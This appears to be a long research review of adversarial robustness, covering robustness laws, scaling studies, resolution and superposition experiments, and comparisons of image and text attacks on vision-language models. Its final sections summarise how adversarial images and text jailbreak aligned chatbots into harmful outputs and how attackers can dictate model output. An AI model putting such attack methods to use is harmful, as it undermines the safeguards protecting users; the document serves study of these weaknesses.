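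MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so the law requires 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, parameters. Real networks needed far fewer in the experiments that Bubeck and Sellke use for comparison, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They suggest replacing the pixel count with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. This range fits the results better, but matching a tenfold range is weak evidence, and they call the comparison highly speculative.

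Using the same adjustment, Bubeck and Sellke made a bolder suggestion, that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They based this on 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count. The robust networks of the time had at most about a billion parameters. But one of the measurements they cite puts ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at about 40, which, multiplied by 14 million, gives 560 million parameters, and those networks already had that many. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason to prefer a higher dimension, since data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Even so, whether the networks were too small depends almost entirely on ImageNet's effective dimension, which nobody knows well.

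### Dropping the assumptions

The law depends on label noise. Without it, a small and smooth classifier might fit everything, as a simple distance rule does for the concentric spheres. If 1% of the training points had wrong labels, a network would have to bend its decision boundary around each of them to fit the data, and only then would the law apply. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers can avoid this requirement by stopping training before the network starts to memorise noise, and that experiments have confirmed the benefit of stopping early.

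"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" tentatively treats the couple of percent of MNIST digits that good models get wrong as the noise. At that noise level, the constants in its formal theorem require about seven million examples, so applying the theorem to MNIST's 60,000 digits is an extrapolation.

Isoperimetry is also doubtful for photographs, because their average brightness varies too much. But the law allows mixtures of several isoperimetric groups, which helps if photographs fall into such groups.

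In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) assume only that the inputs are bounded and prove a law of order √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension d. They also prove a bound for networks of any size, but it grows only as n^(1/d). For MNIST that is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.014, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) assumes that large deviations are exponentially rare, but not as rare as in a bell curve. The full law then holds for networks with at most about 15 parameters per example, and the limit is lower for realistic networks. Only a weaker law holds for larger networks, and under it about n√d parameters might be enough for robustness.

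| Assumptions | Parameters needed for a smooth fit | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise, isoperimetry in all 784 dimensions | n·d | 47 million |
| Label noise, isoperimetry in 15 to 150 effective dimensions | n·d with the smaller d | 0.9 to 9 million |
| Label noise, exponentially rare deviations | n·√d | 1.7 million |
| Label noise, bounded inputs | n | 60,000 |
| No label noise | No minimum from the law | – |

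A network that meets these minimum sizes is not necessarily robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers finding that one type of model stays fragile however large it gets, while another becomes robust at about n·d parameters.

For an agent that learns from a million full-HD screenshots, the first row of the table would require 6 trillion parameters and the third row 2.5 billion. Until someone establishes which row applies, we can't use the law to judge whether robustness on screenshots is out of reach or already feasible.

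### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Neither more data nor a larger network helps if finding a robust classifier takes too much computation. To show this, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which two classes differ only in a few randomly chosen directions of what otherwise looks like bell-curve noise. Anyone who knows the directions can separate the classes with a wide margin. But the averages, spreads and many finer statistics of the data match those of pure noise, so they give almost no hint of what the directions are.

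The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, each known to limited precision. Gradient descent is one, because each step uses an average gradient. Even with exponentially fine precision, such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as copying the label of the nearest one. Bubeck and colleagues believe that these fail too but couldn't prove it. They note that the only known problems this hard for averaging algorithms that another algorithm solves efficiently involve linear equations in finite number systems.

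In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) removed the restriction to averages. They assumed instead that certain cryptographic generators are secure, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell their output from true randomness. They then constructed a task for which some classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier. Cryptography works against the defender here, unlike in the signature scheme of Garg and colleagues.

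Classifying photographs robustly is probably easier than the constructed tasks, on which an efficient learner's robust accuracy is no better than guessing. Adversarially trained networks passed 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. People also learn to label photographs in a way that seems to withstand changes of a grey level or two. Part of the problem may still be computationally hard, such as classifying the images on which today's networks fail.

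### Buying robustness with computing power

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far money could go on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each value by up to eight grey levels. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

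loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

to the results, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better synthetic images lowered E. Adversarial training is expensive to begin with, because computing an attack in ten steps makes each training step nine times as costly.

The fit led to a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record-holder, trained with the same compute, reached 70.69% with 267 million parameters, so it was evidently not limited by having too few. A much larger training run, on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

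The forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computing power. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record run had used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation.

To find out what made up the last 10%, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right on average. If people are right about all the other images, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer,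 so many of these images are not true adversarial examples. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

The evidence for a human limit is weak because it comes from three raters on the team that made the forecast. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% figure doesn't show how accurate people would be against attacks designed to fool them. The result about invalid images is better supported, and it means that a perfect score at this budget isn't a sensible target. On the valid images, there is still a gap of 17 percentage points between people and the network, which changes to the right answer can't explain.

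### The records in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The best entry in each category was as follows.

| Data set and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
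|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last two columns also show that robust models are less accurate when nobody attacks them. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points.

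On CIFAR-10, progress has slowed sharply. The best robust accuracy at eight grey levels rose from 47% in 2018 to 66% in 2021 and 75.28% in 2024, where it remained in July 2026. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved the latest gain without more scale, by taking the 73.71% network and adding operations that suppress small variations in its internal features. The slowdown fits the forecast of a plateau, although the record is still well below 90%. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so researchers may have moved on to other problems.

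Results on ImageNet show no such levelling off. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu and Huang, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, using larger models and more synthetic images. If the attack could change pixel values by at most the usual four grey levels, that is 9 points above the leaderboard's best, though an attacker would still succeed on more than a quarter of images. However, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models, unlike larger image classifiers, aren't consistently more robust, which matters for agents that use a language model to interpret what they see.

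## Experiments that vary or measure dimension

Copying pixels, as in the experiments on enlarged digits and photographs, adds values to an image without adding detail. A real high-resolution picture contains more detail, which a classifier could use well or badly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started with large pictures, shrank them to several sizes, and attacked networks trained at each size.

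### The same pictures at four resolutions

They used VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, the datasets on which they had estimated localisation. The task in VegSeed is to identify which of 15 kinds of vegetable seed a picture shows, in Food-30 which of 30 dishes it shows, and in ResynthDB which of ten image generators made it. Every picture comes in square versions 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide, so the number of values per picture rises 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, while the subject stays the same.

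They trained four kinds of classifier. Three are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50. The fourth is a small classifier on top of the image encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Each kind came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that clean up the input first, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. With four resolutions and three image collections, this makes 192 networks, each given images at only one resolution.

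The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. The researchers tuned it to find the smallest change that worked on each image, then recorded the MSE that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell steeply as resolution rose.

| Collection | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Fall |
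|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67·10⁻⁴ | 4.32·10⁻⁵ | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 3.16·10⁻⁴ | 5.68·10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.11·10⁻⁵ | 3.28·10⁻⁶ | 22-fold |

Only the Food-30 row follows a single design, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On ResynthDB, the most robust network was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. The same MobileNet design shows a 340-fold fall across all four sizes. On Food-30, all 16 designs show falls between 5-fold and 28-fold.

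Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is largest on ResynthDB because telling generators apart depends on weak cues. At 400 pixels, a typical change of only 0.06 grey levels was enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on that dataset. A saved image file stores whole grey levels, so the same mean squared error would mean changing about one value in 290 by one level, and that sparser change might not fool the network.

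However, the networks trained on larger pictures were usually more accurate when nobody attacked them, and under very weak attacks they could still classify more pictures correctly overall.

### Two yardsticks, opposite conclusions

Converting the Food-30 results to ℓ2 sizes reverses the trend.

| Width | Values (n) | MSE | Typical change per value | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 3.16·10⁻⁴ | 4.5 grey levels | 2.0 |
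| 128 | 49,152 | 1.49·10⁻⁴ | 3.1 grey levels | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 8.65·10⁻⁵ | 2.4 grey levels | 4.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 5.68·10⁻⁵ | 1.9 grey levels | 5.2 |

As resolution rose, the ResNet-50 became 2.7 times as robust measured by the ℓ2 size of the change to the image, but 5.6 times as fragile measured by MSE. MSE is the better guide to whether a person would notice the change, so it is fair to say the network became easier to fool for an attacker who has to avoid notice. But the claim that adversarial examples get closer as dimension grows is false for this network if "closer" means straight-line (ℓ2) distance.

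The table can also be used to test two simple accounts of the effect of dimension. If the ℓ2 distance to an error stayed fixed, as the √d law implies, the MSE would fall 39-fold. If the extra pixels were pure copies and the classifier were the best possible, the MSE wouldn't fall. The actual fall is close to 6.2-fold, the square root of 39, so neither account fits. On ResynthDB, seven of the 16 designs show falls of more than 39-fold, so even the ℓ2 distance shrank. No single growth rate describes all three collections.

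Since the pictures have the same subjects at every size, the experiment is good evidence that raising the resolution makes networks trained in this way easier to fool, as measured by MSE. It is much weaker evidence about why, partly because the strength of the adversarial training changed along with the resolution. During training, the attack could take at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had a fixed ℓ2 length, as in the usual form of this attack, the attack could move a picture by at most 2.0. This is an MSE of 3.3·10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels but only 8.3·10⁻⁶ at 400, so the networks for larger pictures would have trained against much fainter changes. That could explain part of the fall for these networks, and why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got better results from adversarial training on full-size photographs than on shrunken ones. It can't explain the 7.8-fold fall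 for the ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

The size of the network's input doesn't fully explain the trend either. The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so its encoder always receives 150,528 values. Yet the MSE needed to fool its ordinary version on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold as the original resolution rose. The cause may be the finer detail in sharper pictures or the way resizing treats small changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish how much of the trend comes from geometry, the images and the design of the networks.

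### The price of a chosen label

The same team attacked the most robust networks again, targeting each label in turn. They used only pictures that neither belonged to the target class nor were already classified as it. The table gives the MSE of these targeted attacks divided by the MSE of attacks aimed at any wrong label.

| Collection | Average target, 64 → 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 → 400 pixels |
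|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 → 2.3 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 → 2.6 | 5.5 → 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 → 3.9 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

Across all sizes, reaching an average target label required a typical change per value 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack did. In practice, attacks succeeded for every pair of starting and target labels. This is more worrying than the untargeted result when an attacker wants an agent to take a specific action, although the classifiers had only 10 to 30 labels.

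Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues see the shrinking gap in MSE as consistent with their theorem on chosen labels, but the agreement is only loose. The theorem limits the extra ℓ2 distance to a constant, which is about 1.0 for 30 labels with equal shares of the cube. On Food-30, the extra distance grew from 1.7 to 3.2 as resolution rose. On VegSeed, it fell from 2.7 to 2.3, still well above the limit for 15 labels. The gap in MSE can shrink even while the extra distance grows, because MSE divides by the number of dimensions, n. Real image classes also don't meet the theorem's density assumption, so the practical finding is supported only by the experiments.

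### How much of the input space each class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that neither the dimension of the input nor that of the images is the main cause. They blame the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a class c, this set is

{x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9},

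where p(c | x) is the network's confidence that input x belongs to c. They call it the network's perceptual manifold, and "class region" will do here.

To sample a class region, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

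- The participation ratio is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.
- The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. This method needs exponentially many samples to be accurate, so its results for class regions are lower bounds.

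| Set of images | Values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Class region, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
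| Region for a caption, CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of all images that match a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom", above a set level. The region for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension.

They argue that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the cube that any picture of a dog must be close to it. A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose that the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random, and let R be the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

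(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the squared distance, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The rest comes from the distance that remains in the directions where the ellipsoid does have width. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, R is 19.3, and the squared distance in 3,072 dimensions is 509 for d = 20, 470 for d = 250 and only 13 for d = 3,060.

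But the size of the region also matters. Reducing R to 5 raises the last figure from 13 to about 310, so a small region can be far from most images even if it has nearly full dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those regions. The squared distance rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600. This pattern appeared even though nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional regions, and it appeared again on ImageNet. For one of the most robust networks, some samples generated from noise looked like horses, dogs and deer, the classes with the lowest participation ratios (between 80 and 140). Nearly all other samples looked like noise to people.

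### What the class-region measurements really measure

The word "dimension" is misleading here, because the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out. Every class region that contains an image has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or fragile, because a network's confidence changes continuously with its input. If it is 95% confident about an image, any small enough change in any direction leaves it above 90%.

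A photograph of a cat with faint grain still looks like a cat to people, and the grain can vary in 3,072 independent ways. The set of images that people would call cats is therefore also full-dimensional, and much larger than a collection of cat photographs. The comparison between 3,060 and 10 is between all the images a network assigns to a class and a small sample of the images people would assign to it.

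Starting the search from noise also creates some of the correlation. By a standard formula from random matrix theory, a million samples of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 131,000 in 150,528 dimensions. The results for the standard CIFAR-10 network and the standard ResNet-50 almost exactly match these figures, so the adjustment hardly moved the images. This shows that a tiny change can make these networks confident that noise is a cat, which is the adversarial vulnerability that the dimension was supposed to explain. With a robust network, the search has to travel further from the noise, which changes the spread of the samples.

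Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs, for the "truck" region. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely followed them, which supports using noise to compare distances. It doesn't show that the dimension estimates would hold from a different starting point.

The cut-offs also exclude many ordinary pictures. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, but a picture needed 90% to count. For CLIP, the required match score was 0.6, while photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption. CLIP's region for "bedroom" therefore contains hardly any ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

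Sample size is a smaller concern. The nearest-neighbour estimates were still rising at a million samples, as was the participation ratio for the standard ResNet-50. But the CIFAR-10 networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, and the correlation depends on that ranking.

Even with perfect estimates, a correlation across existing networks couldn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness, because the networks also differ in design, training data and size. One of them reached 43% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so considerable robustness is possible without a low-dimensional region. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller class regions, without using adversarial examples, and then attack them.

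### Crowding inside the network

Experiments on superposition directly change a possible cause of adversarial examples, at least in small networks. In superposition, a hidden layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "has fur" or "is round", which the layer represents as a direction. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some of them must overlap.

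An attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, so raising one of them by 1 raises the target's reading by 0.2. Raising all 50 by 0.1 then raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. This change has an ℓ2 size of 0.71, and a change of the same size to the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 0.71. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, so the network can seem accurate until someone attacks it.

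Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They kept the input size fixed and varied how often each feature was active, because networks represent more features when each one is rarely active. Across 30 networks, adversarial vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden dimension. It dipped once, where features settle into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

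This shows that vulnerability can change greatly while the ambient dimension stays fixed. Crowding may not be the only cause, since making features rarer also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should make the networks look more robust, not less. They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced crowding in networks that learned from equally sparse data, although these networks were often more robust than their remaining crowding would suggest.

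In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied crowding, the number of classes per dimension, by changing the width of the hidden layer in small networks. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so it is possible to check whether an attack has changed the right answer. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts produced a true adversarial example. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy collapsed.

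| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 hidden dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each class has its own input values, so adding classes also makes the input longer, and differences along a row reflect both crowding and input size. Comparing the two rows helps separate these effects. Ten classes in five hidden dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two gave 11.1%. If both networks had the same number of input values per class, the one with the larger input was far more robust.

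Stevinson and colleagues also predicted the best attack from the overlaps between features. Its direction almost matched that of the changes found by a standard attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when patterns in the data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly, and 5% of the time when the features were independent.

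### From toy networks to image classifiers

Researchers can't yet count the features in a real image network, so they use indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a layer's activity down into a few features at a time, on several versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less crowding. But adversarial training could also make activity easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

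In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce crowding. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated an effective number of features from how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. Adversarial training raised this number by up to a factor of two in networks trained to tell two classes apart, but reduced it by up to 60% in networks with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The number rose up to fourfold in the deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

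These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must become less crowded to become robust. They may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results, because a ResNet-18 has little spare capacity when it must learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the estimates depend on the autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues say that only experiments that change crowding directly can establish cause and effect.

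Stevinson and colleagues came closest to such an experiment on real images. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. Widening this layer from two dimensions to ten, one for each class, reduced the average overlap between the classes from 0.61 to 0.12. As expected, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks well in the narrow version and poorly in the wide one. But accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% when each value could change by two grey levels. They therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

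## Images and text as routes of attack on the same model

A vision-language model can be attacked through its images or its text. Both feed the same language model, so comparing the two attacks is another way to test whether dimension matters. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often of about 50,000, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. For an image, a vision encoder such as CLIP's produces vectors directly, and an adapter converts them into the kind the language model expects. An attacker who changes pixels can therefore produce vectors that no text would produce, since text can only supply the vectors of listed tokens.

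In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) call image input a weak link because it is continuous and high-dimensional. Continuity and high dimensionality are different explanations, and most experiments don't separate them.

### How much output an attacker can dictate

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) proposes that models are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has. An ImageNet classifier takes 150,528 values and picks one of 1,000 labels. With so few labels in so large a space, the input regions assigned to different labels can border each other almost everywhere. If the output had more dimensions than the input, most regions couldn't be neighbours, and a typical input would have few adversarial examples nearby.

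Image classifiers have too few labels to test this, but each extra token that a language model writes multiplies the number of possible outputs by about 50,000. Fort changed the vectors of the first a tokens of a text, using gradients to make the model continue with a sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence he could force in half of his attempts was

t_max = κ · a,

where κ is a constant for each model. It was 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and up to 128 for one with 1.4 billion. When Fort changed only an eighth, a quarter or half of the numbers in each vector, the forced sequence shrank in proportion. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the model stayed the same and only the number of dimensions under attack changed.

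Fort then compared the number of bits the attacker changes with the number of output bits this controls. In the 70-million-parameter model, each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. By changing one vector, the attacker can dictate 24.2 output tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. Across five models of the same family (Pythia), this ratio ranged from 15 to 25 (Fort's abstract gives 16 to 25). The ratio isn't universal, since it was 49 for Phi-1, a Microsoft model.

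Attacking the text itself was much harder. Fort replaced tokens one position at a time, trying every token on the list. In the 70-million-parameter model, it took about eight substituted tokens to control one output token, compared with 1/24 of a single token's vector. A vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control as a token. Because a vector holds 525 times as many bits, the hypothesis predicts a gap of 525, about 2.6 times the measured one. But this search can miss good combinations of tokens, so fewer than eight may be enough, which would make the true gap smaller than 200 and the prediction less accurate.

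The law also doesn't account for the size of the change, which Fort didn't limit. It measures how much of the output an attacker can control, whereas the theorems about classifiers concern how close the nearest adversarial example is. Some limit of this kind follows from counting alone, since 8,192 bits can't select among more than 2⁸¹⁹² outputs in any model. In the experiments, attackers reached about 5% of that limit, measured in bits, in the smallest Pythia model and a similar share in the others.

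Even if the hypothesis is right, text is still not safe. At eight input tokens per output token, an attacker who wrote 1,000 tokens of a web page could dictate about 120 tokens of output, which is more than enough for a harmful command.

### What later measurements changed

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, but their aim was to compress text. They placed a trainable vector in front of a frozen language model and adjusted it until the model reproduced a given text with at least 99% of tokens correct.

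| Model | Numbers per vector | Fort, random tokens | Kuratov and colleagues, random words | Kuratov and colleagues, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | 316 | 512 |

The two studies' results for random text nearly agree for the two larger Pythia models, although the studies defined success differently. Kuratov and colleagues also confirmed that control grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

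They corrected the law by showing that the limit on control depends on how surprising the text is to the model, not on its length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, one vector could make the model produce 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of random words. An attacker who wants fluent output can therefore control more of it than Fort's random targets suggest.

Dimension alone can't easily explain the last two rows of the table. Both models use vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet one vector controls two to three times as much text in the Llama model. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use more of each vector's capacity. Dimension limits that capacity, and training determines how much of it an attacker can use.

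Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) found in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* that two learned vectors can make a frozen model output hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass. Such strong control therefore doesn't require the model to read its own earlier output.

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) studied smaller text classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*. They found that adversarial texts worked well mainly on classifiers whose word vectors had the same dimension as those of the model the texts were made for. This finding is about transfer and doesn't show that classifiers with longer vectors are easier to fool, so the study is less relevant here than its title suggests.

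### The same model attacked both ways

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce a toxic phrase by attacking them through text, then tried the same on vision-language models through images. The better of two text attacks could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded in at most 8% of attempts on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. Image attacks succeeded every time on all four models tested, including two versions of MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. On one of these, the average change had an ℓ2 size of 2.5, or about 1.6 out of 255 levels per colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

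Qi and colleagues made a closer comparison on MiniGPT-4. In that model, an image takes up the space of 32 tokens, so they compared an adversarial image with 32 tokens of adversarial text. Both attacks had the same objective and ran for 5,000 steps, but the text attack took about 12 times as much computation. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests in four categories, and how often it continued provocative sentences in a toxic way.

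| Harmful outputs | No attack | Image, up to 16 grey levels | Image, any change | Text, any 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Toxic continuations | 34.8% | 53.6% | 66.0% | 54.8% |

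The unrestricted image was the most effective attack in every row. The restricted image was less effective than text on disinformation and about as effective on toxic continuations. On violence and crime, the text attack made the model less compliant than it was with no attack. Images therefore had an uneven advantage over text on this model, and Qi and colleagues warn that better methods of searching for adversarial text could narrow it.

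More recent work often combines the two routes. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing either the image or the text component weakened a joint attack. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attacker used one open model to alter pictures and their captions, then asked other models whether each pair matched. The attack succeeded on about 70% of pairs for two Qwen2.5-VL models and 94% for a LLaVA model. However, altering a caption can change whether it matches the picture, so some answers counted as model errors may have been correct.

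### Are adversarial texts rare, or hard to find?

Text attacks could be less successful than image attacks because few adversarial texts exist. There are certainly fewer possible texts than possible changes to an image. Qi and colleagues count about 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word list, or 425 bits. Changing each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by at most one level gives about 239,000 bits.

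However, an attacker doesn't need that much choice to get a harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues aimed for one to three toxic tokens, because a model that starts a harmful reply usually continues it. By Fort's figure for the 70-million-parameter model, 30 input tokens can dictate about 3.6 output tokens. If anything similar holds for Vicuna, texts that would have worked existed in most cases, and the attacks failed to find them.

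Carlini and colleagues tested this possibility directly on GPT-2, an older language model. They put huge numbers of token sequences in front of ordinary text and recorded the cases in which the model produced a very unlikely next token, so they knew that each case had a solution. The two text attacks found a solution in 11% and 3% of these cases. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the attacks still found only 31% and 10%.

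Searching for adversarial text is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, see whether the output moves in the right direction, and continue. But a token can only be swapped for a different token, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement might help, and the attacker has to try many of them.

Text attacks have since improved. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a text-only attack that succeeded in 47% of attempts on GPT-4.1 and 19% on GPT-5. Nearly all the earlier attacks it tested on GPT-5 had a success rate of zero. The input had no more dimensions than before, so adversarial texts already existed and the earlier attacks failed to find them. Search difficulty therefore explains at least part of the gap between images and text, and probably most of it for goals as loose as "produce something harmful". For long,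 exact outputs, the smaller number of possible texts matters more.

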